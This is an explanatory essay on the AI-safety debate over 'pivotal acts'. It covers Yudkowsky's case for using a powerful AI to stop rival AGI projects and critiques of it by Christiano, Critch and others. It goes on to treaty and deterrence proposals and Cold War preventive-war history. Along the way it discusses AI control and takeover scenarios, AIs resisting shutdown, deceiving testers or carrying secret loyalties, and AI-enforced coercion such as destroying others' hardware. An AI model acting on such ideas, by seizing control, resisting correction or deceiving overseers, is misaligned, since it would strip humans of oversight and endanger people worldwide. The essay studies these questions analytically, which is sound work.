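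The wartime scientists were not willing to risk setting fire to the atmosphere, even to beat Hitler. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might do this. Arthur Compton, who directed the research in Chicago, wrote in *Atomic Quest* (1956) that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, his enmity towards the Nazis was still below 1. The physicists were then able to calculate that the atmosphere was safe, but nobody can yet do an equally reliable calculation of the risk from a superintelligence.

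The race also helped to produce a real competitor. American and British physicists had stopped publishing papers on fission to keep their results from Germany. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that these papers had disappeared from American journals, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Soviet spies were also reporting on the British and American projects, and the Soviet Union began its own programme within a year.

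## What is a pivotal act, and why would anyone propose one?

The Manhattan Project gave the United States a four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, which it did not use to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Yudkowsky thinks that whoever builds AGI first must stop others from building theirs, because the next developer, or the one after, could kill everyone by accident. He calls an action big enough to end that danger a pivotal act.

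### A billion years later

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference website that Yudkowsky helped to set up, defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The long period excludes things that matter a great deal now but don't change the final outcome. The opposite of a pivotal act is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference over the same period. An AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips would count as an existential catastrophe, but a mass malfunction in which robotic cars run down pedestrians would not, because humanity would recover.

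"Pivotal" used to cover both good and bad events, including an AI taking over the universe and the prevention of such a takeover. This was awkward because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it, so the difficulty of a pivotal act depended heavily on which kind was meant. In November 2021, an editor rewrote the entry, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to match how researchers already used the term. Since then, it has meant only good events that secure a win or make one far more likely.

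The entry dates from 2015, but few people used the term until after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a series of conversations about AI risk in 2021. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on LessWrong, most people picked up the term from context and never read the definition.

Arbital suggests that making some people much cleverer than anyone now alive might be pivotal, as might using an AI to prevent hostile superintelligences from arising, preferably for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage. It excludes curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis, because none of these would solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence. It considers a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies a borderline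 case.

Some of these acts attack nobody, such as enhancing human intelligence, which is closer to medicine than to war. The term has a violent reputation mostly because of one example about computer chips, which Yudkowsky chose for a different purpose.

### Keeping the term narrow

Yudkowsky expected people to stretch the term, so he marked it as "guarded". *Guarded definition*, another entry in the same collection, explains that the person who reserves such a term wants its meaning to stay narrow, and that stretching it is unusually discourteous.

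He worried particularly about research money. Suppose a donor who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". Making a superintelligence safe is very hard, so a researcher may prefer a paper that is sure to get finished, such as one on robotic lorries and unemployment. The researcher can connect this to extinction by arguing that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries more hostile and so more likely to start an AI arms race. Every link may be true, but growth depends on thousands of other things, so the paper's effect on the risk of extinction is tiny, and the donor has paid for work that universities would have done anyway.

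A harder case is an AI sealed off so thoroughly that it can only produce proofs of theorems chosen beforehand. A machine checks each proof and then discards it. This would be a wonderful tool for mathematicians, and mathematics is useful in AI safety. But it fails the test too, because nobody has an obvious way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable. Yudkowsky allows that a reader might think of a way, in which case MIRI would treat the device as a high priority.

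To explain what counts as pivotal, Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AI systems. The aces are superintelligences, red if they are good for humanity and black if they are ruinous, and dealing continues until an ace appears. If the deck is well shuffled, the chance that the first ace is red depends only on the proportion of aces that are red. Adding or removing ordinary cards makes no difference, nor does dealing 1% more slowly. A card that raised the red share from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, even though the game would continue. A joker that permanently kept all aces from being drawn would also change the game completely, though not necessarily for the better. A card that raised the red share from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

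In the example that goes with the 90% card, an AI builds a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies 10,000 times faster than ordinary thought. Each copy gets about 27 years of working time in one day. The researchers still have to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, and they might fail. But they are no longer racing every other laboratory in the world, and they have all the time they need to check their work. The best strategy for everyone else concerned about the problem also changes overnight.

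The deck analogy shows why some work is beside the point, but it is less convincing about small improvements. Forty cards that each raised the red share by one percentage point would take it from 50% to 90%, yet none of them would be pivotal. A commenter on the LessWrong post made roughly this objection and proposed dropping the term. He compared AI to a nuclear power plant. A team of heroic firefighters may occasionally save a plant, but engineers don't design plants to depend on one. They make plants safe with many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading.

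Another commenter replied that a general rule about complicated systems is no help if AGI is the exception, and that an AGI left alone would by default destroy the world. The post's writer was less sure, but thought that many plans that sound helpful would still leave the world in danger even if people carried out all of them. It is fair to ask anyone who relies on small steps to show that those steps would be enough together, but this argument doesn't show that they must fall short.

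The post criticizes the use of "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Delay alone doesn't improve the odds of a good outcome, but it may help a lot if someone uses the extra time to improve them. One commenter therefore suggested that a six-year delay would qualify if there were also a plan that would succeed given six years. Otherwise, the delay has to last as long as the work takes.

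### The argument of *AGI Ruin*

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 reasons to expect that building AGI will kill everyone. The case for a pivotal act comes near the beginning.

1. One developer's safe AGI does not stop other people from building an unsafe one.
2. The ability to build AGI spreads. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leader could destroy the world, five others could too. If the most powerful developers all hold back, they only put this off, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.
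3. There is only one first critical try. People can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but if a sufficiently powerful AI turns out to be misaligned, nobody survives to correct it.
4. Any AI strong enough to stop all the other projects is strong enough to be dangerous itself. It has to do things that people can't do, using plans they can't fully check.
5. So there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning a task that ends the danger but needs only an AI too weak to do much harm.

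The first people to build AGI must therefore make a dangerous machine safe on the first try, then quickly use it for something enormous. Yudkowsky thinks this will probably fail. He says he would accept an AGI that carried out the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he sees the alternative as the near-certain death of all eight billion.

People propose pivotal acts mainly because, if everyone dies when the fifth or sixth developer is careless, being careful oneself isn't enough, and the first careful developers have only a short time to do something about the rest. Yudkowsky had put it more bleakly in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). He said that a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later, and that a handful of major governments couldn't either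 unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

### Which premises carry the conclusion?

Hardly anyone disputes that one safe AGI leaves other people free to build a dangerous one. If the ability to build AGI also spreads, something has to change after the first AGI to stop that from happening. Concluding that the change must be a single act, or that an AI must carry it out, also requires the claims about weak AI and Yudkowsky's largely unstated assumption that several weaker measures would not add up to enough.

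His argument against weak acts is that if stopping every dangerous project didn't take a superhuman mind, people could do it now. They can't, so it must take a superhuman mind, which is dangerous. The weak step is inferring that a job takes a superhuman mind because people can't do it. People can't do some jobs because they are too difficult to understand, and others because there is too much to do. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reappraisal by a LessWrong writer who isn't an alignment researcher, gives an example from computer security. By spring 2026, AI could read all the source code of an application and test dozens of possible faults overnight. The writer could not have done this alone but could follow every step when the AI explained it. An AI that does an enormous amount of understandable work might be useful without being able to outwit the people who check it.

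It is uncertain how much that helps. Finding faults in software is useful, but it doesn't stop a careless laboratory, and Yudkowsky always challenges people who propose something modest to explain how their proposal would stop one. A commenter on the reappraisal added that people might need months or years to understand a really powerful AI's design for some new technology, and might not have that long.

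Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, replied to *AGI Ruin* within about a week. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees with much of it. He thinks that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity in something like a sudden coup, that the world might respond very badly to warnings, and that "don't build powerful AI" is a difficult policy to enforce. He also accepts that there is a first critical try, but he rejects the idea that nobody can learn anything useful before it. He says researchers can build small models of the ways alignment fails and test whether their methods for looking inside an AI work. But nothing forces a company to solve these problems before it sells the product, which Christiano considers much more of a problem for institutions than for science.

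Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act "misguided". He thinks well-behaved AI systems could speed up alignment research, produce convincing demonstrations of the danger, and use up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow. No single one of these contributions would have to be decisive. He also thinks that by the time an AI could easily overpower humanity, slightly less capable systems would already have transformed research, so a pivotal act would take place in a very different world from today's.

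That last point depends on AI improving gradually, so that each new system is only a little more capable than the one before and people can adjust their safety methods as they go. The 2026 reappraisal found that progress since 2022 had looked more like this than like the sudden jumps Yudkowsky expected, and that Christiano had better predicted how companies would train and use AI. But one reader pointed out that danger needn't rise in step with ability. It could stay close to zero for many generations, then climb steeply once a system can deceive its testers without being caught. We would see a smooth record up to 2026 in either case, as long as the climb hadn't begun.

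The claim about spreading has fared differently. China's freely downloadable models fit Yudkowsky's expectation that a lead wouldn't last, but *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* objects that training the most advanced systems has become vastly more expensive since 2022 and relies on the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people, which gives governments many places to intervene. The writer thinks governments could hold AI back for much longer than two years if they were serious, and cites Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares in support. A reader defended the original wording because Yudkowsky had said only that restraint buys time and had allowed for a complete worldwide halt. The disagreement matters for the whole argument because, if governments can stop the spread by ordinary means, a superhuman machine isn't needed to do it.

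My summary of the dispute would be too neat if it left out how much the two men's judgements depend on guesses about politics.

Christiano thinks a successful international policy against dangerous AI would be unusual by historical standards, but still much more likely than the overall odds Yudkowsky gives for humanity's survival. He says that preferring a pivotal act requires extreme confidence about how governments work, and he sees no sign that Yudkowsky knows enough about them to justify that confidence.

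### "Burn all GPUs"

The example that made pivotal acts notorious is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which companies train and run most advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that he doesn't advocate doing this. He uses it to illustrate how powerful an AI would have to be to keep anyone else from destroying the world, and calls it a mild overestimate.

He had two reasons for choosing an act he didn't favour. Every real candidate he knew of was too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss in public, and he could truthfully tell anyone shocked by this one that nobody should do it. He also thought it a poor choice technically, because an AI that had to find particular objects all over the world, among people and everything they depend on, without harming any of them, would be needlessly hard to make safe.

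The example is a useful yardstick for safety proposals. Many of them make AI safe by making it weak, and Yudkowsky asks of each whether the resulting system could still do something on this scale. Usually it couldn't. He compares such systems to a sponge, which is safe but wouldn't stop another company from building a dangerous AI six months later.

Destroying the chips once would not meet Yudkowsky's definition, because manufacturers would make more and within a generation the world would be back where it started. Meanwhile, researchers would probably have found better methods, so AGI might run on older or fewer machines. To qualify, the act would have to include a lasting way to prevent replacements until someone had solved the alignment problem and it was safe to lift the ban. When Yudkowsky discussed the idea online in 2021, readers doubted that even this would hold, because ordinary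 processors can do much of the same work and designers would try to make chips that escaped the ban.

Yudkowsky admitted in the same discussion that he couldn't see how anyone would get into a position to do it. He didn't expect the owners of the leading laboratories, or their governments, to knowingly go along with any deliberate pivotal act. He thought this political problem looked much less impossible than alignment, but he didn't know how to solve it. The premises of *AGI Ruin* explain why a pivotal act might be necessary, but not who would be willing and able to carry it out.

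### An AI for one task

If a pivotal act needs a powerful AI, its designers would want that AI to perform the act and do nothing else. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes such a system, which follows human orders of limited scope. Bostrom called this a genie and the alternative a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement. Alexander's gardener, who rules the universe on humanity's behalf, is a sovereign.

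It is hard to limit how much an AI does to carry out an order. Suppose someone tells an AI to paint one car pink, and the AI tries to maximise its chance of success. After painting the car, it may be 99% sure that it has succeeded, but it will have reason to keep going because its goal has no stopping point and it can always become slightly surer, for example by repainting the car, guarding it, or keeping people away from it. A task-limited AI needs a goal that it can finish, so that beyond some point extra effort is worth nothing to it. It also needs some general tendency to avoid side effects. A crude version of that tendency can go wrong too, because an AI told to minimise its impact might rearrange everything else to do so.

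If designers could solve these problems, a genie would have several advantages over a sovereign. It could ask its users what they meant, before starting or halfway through. It would need only enough power for the job. Its makers would have to explain only the job, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Explaining that is difficult, but probably easier than explaining everything people value.

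Some designs also restrict what the AI may think about. A "behaviourist genie" has a deep understanding of the material world but doesn't model human minds in any detail, which should make it worse at manipulating people. In the story of the fifty researchers, a genie of this kind builds the scanner. In *Limited AGI* (2017), Yudkowsky prefers limits that keep an AI from looking for dangerous plans over ones that rely on it to reject those it finds. He warns that such limits are hard to design. More power is useful for almost any task, so a capable AI has a reason to acquire it, and an AI with broad abilities can often develop a narrow ability that its designers left out.

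Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this on the Arbital page, and neither persuaded the other. Christiano thought a genie that had to consult people on every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical, especially if they needed other genies to help them decide. He suggested an AI that predicts what its users would say and asks them only occasionally. He thought it would make mistakes but would be very unlikely to predict that its users wanted to die. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can learn to make a burrito with few side effects without predicting what people would think of AI burrito-making and its long-term effects on society. He also feared that a powerful AI relying on predicted approval would search for an extreme proposal that people would approve by mistake.

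Yudkowsky (2016) reported in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that MIRI and related organisations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task-limited AI. Their hopes were modest. According to the Arbital page, moving from a sovereign to a genie might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

By 2022 Yudkowsky had mostly given up on it. In *AGI Ruin* he still ranks an AI that accepts correction above a sovereign AI that knows exactly what humanity wants, but he expects both to fail in the time available. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't achieve the goal if it is switched off. MIRI later turned towards campaigning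 for an international treaty.

Christiano thinks MIRI's failure with one approach is weak evidence that the goal is unworkable, since established research fields routinely solve problems that MIRI probably couldn't. The 2026 reappraisal adds that people can already give AI agents many kinds of limited tasks and change the instructions halfway through, generally without resistance. Most readers of the older theory would have predicted worse. But the theory was about systems with consistent long-term aims and a real chance of defeating their users, and one reader of the reappraisal thought that AI would become harder to correct as it became more coherent. Good behaviour in coding assistants is therefore weaker evidence about a machine able to shut down every other AI project on earth.

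### Who is in charge afterwards?

Some pivotal acts would lead to what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. That authority can prevent threats to its own position and settle the most important matters everywhere. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligence, so the term doesn't imply that the authority is good. A decisive strategic advantage would let its holder create a singleton.

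A pivotal act need not make anyone a ruler. The fifty researchers could spend their extra centuries on alignment and publish the results, and enhancing human intelligence might even spread power more widely. A world government also isn't automatically pivotal. It is listed among the borderline cases, and it could monitor dangerous technology for decades without learning how to make a superintelligence safe.

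Acts that work by prevention, by contrast, require somebody, or some machine, to stop every AI project in the world for as long as necessary, which means deciding which projects are dangerous, finding them and overruling any government that objects. That authority would be a singleton on this one subject. Its makers might intend it to leave everything else alone, and Yudkowsky's preference for limited tasks is partly an attempt to ensure this. But that limit would depend on the laboratory's restraint because, as Christiano observes, a laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order.

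The Arbital page makes a similar concession about the people giving the orders. A sovereign's makers face their greatest temptation while building it, before they have much special power, whereas a genie's users can be tempted every day because it keeps taking orders after it works. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, wants a large change of course that isn't carried out entirely by one institution or machine. If one does carry it out, the limits on the task have to constrain the users as well as the AI, but most of the technical work on genies concerns only the AI.

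## Does planning a pivotal act provoke the conflict it is meant to end?

Most technical work on pivotal acts is about how the AI should behave once somebody switches it on. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who used to work at MIRI, thinks the trouble would start years earlier, when a laboratory decided to eventually shut down all the others and began hiring people to do it. He argued this in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), posted seven weeks before Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*.

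Critch was responding to dozens of people who, he says, had argued that because some other project will probably build an unsafe AGI, the first group to build a safe one should use it to destroy the others' hardware. When he pressed them, some said they were joking, but at least a dozen meant it. Critch agrees about the danger, but he thinks the conclusion doesn't follow and that merely intending to carry out such a plan does harm.

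### What the intention does

The methods Critch has in mind include hacking into competitors' systems and wiping their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips, flooding the media with campaigns to get them shut down by law, and threatening to do such things unless they stop. A company with plans like these needs staff who can tolerate being at odds with everyone else. Critch expects other institutions to stop trusting it. He also expects its staff to stop trusting each other as it grows, because new recruits who disagree with the plan will start to look like traitors. His second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, describes a chief executive's worry that a developer willing to break property law and cross borders for the greater good might also slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company.

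If the team did get a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to act before competitors could stop it or defend themselves. That pressure would make it harder to judge whether an AI was deceiving the team.

Rivals would hear about the plan, because people change jobs. They would learn that somebody intends to invade their property, perhaps hurting them by accident, and that whoever wins the race will impose its own theory of safety on the rest. Both would give them reason to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a credible plan of this kind raises enmity, because the losers would lose their own projects as well as the race.

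Critch offers these as predictions and doesn't describe a company where they came true. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy. But OpenAI's early emails give his mechanism some support, because its founders hurried partly out of fear of DeepMind's intentions, and that fear may have been mistaken. If a mistaken belief about a rival's intentions can speed up a race, a rival's real plan for a pivotal act probably can too.

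### A game with two developers

*Claim*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models one part of the problem as a simple game. (Its author warns that a computer did the algebra and that nobody checked the results carefully.) Two equally capable developers each choose whether to accelerate or hold back. An AGI project ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to both developers. If neither builds AGI, both get 0. The first to build a safe AGI gets *u*₁, and the other gets *u*₂, which is slightly less.

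If the winner performs a pivotal act, it controls all later development. Only one AGI ever matters, so the world runs the risk *p* once even when both developers race. If the winner leaves the loser alone, both AGIs get built and the world runs the risk twice. The table shows what a developer should expect when its rival has already decided to accelerate, with *p* = 60%, *u*₁ = 1 and *u*₂ = 0.8.

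| | Value of accelerating too | Value of holding back | Risk of catastrophe if both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner stops all other projects | −0.24 | −0.28 | 60% |
| The winner leaves the other project alone | −0.70 | −0.28 | 84% |

In the first row, joining the race adds no danger and gives the developer an even chance of coming first, so it should join even if it only slightly prefers its own victory to its rival's. Both developers would be better off if neither accelerated, but neither gains by being the only one to stop. In the second row, joining adds another chance of disaster, so a developer that only slightly prefers to win should stay out.

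The last column supports the case for a pivotal act, which cuts the risk from 84% to 60% if both developers are going to race anyway. The game also leaves out what Critch fears most, that hurrying raises *p*, and what Yudkowsky fears most, that more developers are on their way.

### Would outsiders help?

Critch says the argument for force wrongly assumes that the laboratory has to do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems, which it can show to influential people who hadn't believed them possible. Those people can then help to regulate the technology. He does think humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't want the companies building AGI to plan it.

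John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. This work still isn't banned, despite frightening demonstrations of it and plenty of ideas for regulating it. Wentworth thought a ban on dangerous AI would be much harder, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and no giant industry depends on making one. He asked what would lead governments to do better with AI. Yudkowsky more bluntly told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, and called the proposal a fairytale about what people wouldn't need to do "in a brighter world than this".

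In a later discussion, Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, suggested that governments see pandemics and AI differently. He argued that Covid was terrible for people but mostly made states stronger, whereas an AI that could overthrow a government threatens the government itself. Someone else pointed to the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which were far more disruptive than anything the United States had done about dangerous biology. The restrictions are good evidence that governments take AI seriously, but weaker evidence that they are willing to restrain it jointly, because the policy holds back a competitor and leaves American laboratories free to continue.

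Wentworth later conceded that he deserved to lose some credit for his prediction, though perhaps not much, because the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI work. Policy has also changed on his biological example, gain-of-function research. The United States paused funding for some of it from 2014 to 2017, and Donald Trump ordered new restrictions in May 2025. Neither was a worldwide ban, so his question remains open, though one example could not have settled it anyway.

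### Which plan is less impossible?

Wentworth also objected that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the problems of acting together. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act without considering the years of hostile intention needed to reach it. Wentworth replied that, even allowing for how rivals would react to the intention, aiming for a single-actor plan raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude".

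Wentworth is right that a plan with serious problems can still be the best one available. But his own claim is very strong. If the joint route's chance of success is two orders of magnitude lower than the alternative's, he must think it is at most 1%. His argument therefore depends almost entirely on his pessimism about governments, for which he gave one example.

Another commenter asked what the team would do the day after destroying the chips, when every government on earth would regard it as an enemy. To survive, it would have to defeat the world's armies or win over their governments, and then more or less govern the world itself. An AI that could do all this safely sounds about as hard to build as one that is safe in general, but the appeal of a pivotal act was supposed to be that it needed only an AI that was easier to build. One suggested reply was that AI-written propaganda might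 work without antagonising governments.

Someone else doubted that a company could get that far. The nearest state would probably seize an AGI as soon as it learned of one. Threatening everyone else works only if the company is itself safe from attack, and this one could expect police with search warrants or, in some countries, a missile strike. Intelligence alone wouldn't remove the delay in building new weapons, which need factories and suppliers. These objections make provocation more dangerous than in Critch's account, where the frightened rivals are mostly other companies.

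Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the discussion of joint plans but objected to making pivotal acts a taboo subject. He argued that even if there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need one, a taboo would leave people unprepared in exactly those cases. Kulveit thought the concept already narrowed people's attention to sudden, dramatic interventions, and that the proposals dismissed on LessWrong were the gentler ones. Each man gave the other's favoured route about a 2 to 5% chance of being what saves the future. Another participant had noticed this habit earlier and thought it odd that everybody judged other people's plans more impossible than their own.

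### Good teams and the dark side

Scott Alexander agreed that founding a company in order to commit a pivotal act might be a bad idea. But he thought that a decent team that happened to find itself with an AI that could stop all the other projects should seriously consider using it that way, because its position would suggest that others were close behind and that regulation had failed. He didn't expect this norm to speed up the race, because good teams should be equally happy for any other good team to get there first. They would still have a reason to race a bad team, but they would have that reason without the norm.

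Alexander admitted that "good" and "bad" were simplistic, but the simplification matters more than he acknowledged. A team has to recognise its rival as good before it can relax, and OpenAI's founders didn't see DeepMind that way. Even teams that agree about values can disagree about whose AI is safe.

A team may use its AI before it is safe even if no team is biased in judging its own AI. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe what happens when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone. The one who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the action's value. If five teams each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their AI is ready, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If good teams are expected to seize the opportunity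 to act, this risk rises with the number of good teams.

One reader objected to pivotal acts on moral grounds. He compared them to getting gain-of-function research banned by releasing an engineered virus that makes people favour a ban, and quoted *Star Wars*: "You were supposed to destroy the dark side, not join them!" Wentworth countered with the example of a harmless virus that makes everybody immune to all other viruses. If it worked as described, he said, he would obviously release it, because official approval would take at least a decade and many people would die in the meantime. He thought most people's real objection was that pivotal acts sound like something a villain would do. He said people get their sense of good behaviour partly from stories, in which heroes often do stupid things because those things look heroic, and he sometimes advises people to think of themselves as villains.

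Wentworth's example is a fair warning about where moral reactions come from, but it assumes that the virus works as intended. Societies forbid people to release home-made viruses partly because someone who sincerely believes a virus is harmless may be wrong. This reason applies even more strongly to an AI that might be deceiving its makers. Suspicion of secret plans to save the world also doesn't come only from fiction. In his second post, Critch took up Wentworth's word and used it to argue against filling a laboratory with people who think like villains.

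### Pivotal processes

That post, from June 2022, came after *AGI Ruin*, and Critch agreed with the earlier piece's claim that no AI weak enough to be safe could carry out a pivotal act. He saw this as a reason for no single actor to try. He still wanted the world to change course, but through what he calls a pivotal process, in which many institutions each carry out part of the change.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of emitters is ready to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI, using non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and various states installed them in their own territory. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* leaves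 aside whether such a system would be enough, and Critch doesn't predict that humanity will manage the coordination. He claims only that a piecemeal change is safer to attempt and causes less alarm.

Yudkowsky replied by asking how the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters would monitor every computer, what it would do to countries that refused, whether drones would kill the leaders who objected, and who would control the drones. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's version sounded milder because it was vague.

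A commenter with a technical background thought a non-nuclear pulse would probably still need an explosive warhead, which would make the network a set of missiles aimed at computers. A false alarm would launch a missile, and if the system were in the United States and the suspected AI in China, that missile would be fired at China. Another reader doubted that the detector could be made secure, because software that must recognise rogue AI and take regular updates would be complicated enough for a clever AI to hack.

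Yudkowsky is right in his reply that spreading a coercive system over many institutions doesn't make it voluntary for a country that refuses it. But he overlooks that each participant can inspect the plan, bargain over it and refuse to install its part, whereas a laboratory's targets would learn of the plan when their machines stopped working. A government that can see what is coming, and has some say in it, has less reason to rush. However, the freedom to refuse could also leave gaps in the system.

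### From laboratories to governments

Since 2022, the best-known proposals have assigned the decision to use force to states instead of companies. Yudkowsky made the same shift in a March 2023 article for *Time*, where he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He developed the idea with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

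Under their treaty, all the hardware that could train or run more powerful AI would go to places where inspectors from several countries could monitor it. Nobody knows how many chips are too many, so they suggest a very low limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. It would be illegal to own more than that without monitoring, or to publish research on more efficient AI methods. If a country built an unmonitored data centre anyway, the treaty's members would first explain how frightened they were and try diplomacy. If that failed, they should be ready to sabotage or bomb the site, even at some risk of nuclear war.

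This proposal is at least as coercive as the immune system that Yudkowsky mocked, but he and Soares say openly what would happen to a country that refused. It also avoids much of Critch's problem. The rule is public and applies to the countries that make it, and a government can avoid being bombed by accepting inspectors. No member gains control of AGI, so there is no reward for reaching it first. The proposal could still provoke countries that never consented, and the danger would be highest during the negotiations, when a government that expected a ban might hurry to finish building AGI.

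In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that a government project to win a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke rivals into hostile countermeasures, which is Critch's argument applied to states. They expect the threat of these countermeasures to keep the peace without a treaty, because no country should bother to bid for dominance if it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already roughly describes the situation. The sabotage would begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to bombing data centres, so they advise putting data centres far from cities.

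Critch expects frightened rivals to speed up, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to sabotage the leader. A rival will do whichever is easier. Sabotage is the better choice if data centres are large, visible and fragile. If a country can hide its work or protect it from attack, rivals can't rely on stopping it and have to race too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument also depends on the threat of sabotage being mutual. A country that could disable everybody else's projects while protecting its own would have the means to carry out a pivotal act.

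Sabotage may delay the target's programme but also make the target more committed to it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm decision, and that the attack led Saddam to start a secret and more determined programme.

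| Proposal | Who may use force? | Against what? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's pivotal act | One company, through its AI | All other AGI projects | As soon as it thinks its AI is safe enough |
| Critch's immune system | The states and companies running the network | Equipment that seems to run a rogue AI | When the system detects one |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Member governments | Unmonitored data centres, including those of non-members | After warnings and diplomacy fail |
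| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's deterrence | Any rival state | A bid for AI dominance | Before it succeeds |

Researchers who study seizures of power ask how to keep anyone from reaching the position described in the first row. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar name three things that would help a small group take over a country: AI workers loyal to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties trained into AI systems, and exclusive access to the most capable AI. They want developers to make AI refuse to help with a coup, even if a company's chief executive or a head of state orders it. They also want outside experts to search AI systems for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the strongest systems.

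A company preparing a forcible pivotal act would need exclusive access, an obedient AI workforce, and probably secrecy. To outsiders, and perhaps to many of its staff, this would look exactly like preparing for a coup. The safeguards would therefore obstruct both coups and pivotal acts. Anyone who thinks a pivotal act is humanity's only hope should find this alarming, but Critch would consider it an advantage. The recommendation to share access conflicts with Yudkowsky's fear of AGI spreading, but less so if many people supervise one system than if each of them gets a copy.

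### When only one country had the bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some people wanted it to use that position to stay the only one. General Groves wrote in January 1946 that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic", they would not let any country outside their firm alliances make such weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. Winston Churchill, then in opposition, said in October 1948 that the West should bring matters to a head and reach a final settlement before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

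The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, gave the fullest argument. He expected the monopoly on the bomb to end, and then a war between the two sides that might end civilisation. He thought only a world government could prevent that war, so the West should invite the Soviet Union to join one and threaten war if it refused. He was fairly sure that Stalin would give way. In a private letter of May 1948, he accepted that western Europe might be lost and devastated in a war, but still thought it would be worth fighting. That November he told an audience at Westminster School that the West could fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb, fight afterwards, or submit.

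Russell later denied having supported preventive war, then admitted in a 1959 television interview with John Freeman that he had. Scholars still disagree about what he supported. Ray Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), says that Russell mostly wanted a conditional threat, which he hoped would make war unnecessary. Russell told Freeman that you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called.

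Stalin probably would have called an American nuclear bluff. In August 1945, within two weeks of the destruction of Hiroshima, he ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American atomic monopoly made Soviet diplomacy more stubborn, because Stalin wanted to show that nobody could intimidate him. When he blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the United States had about fifty atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none.

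War might not have worked either. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. They estimated it would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. American officials also overestimated how long they had before the Soviet Union built a bomb. It tested one on 29 August 1949, when the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date.

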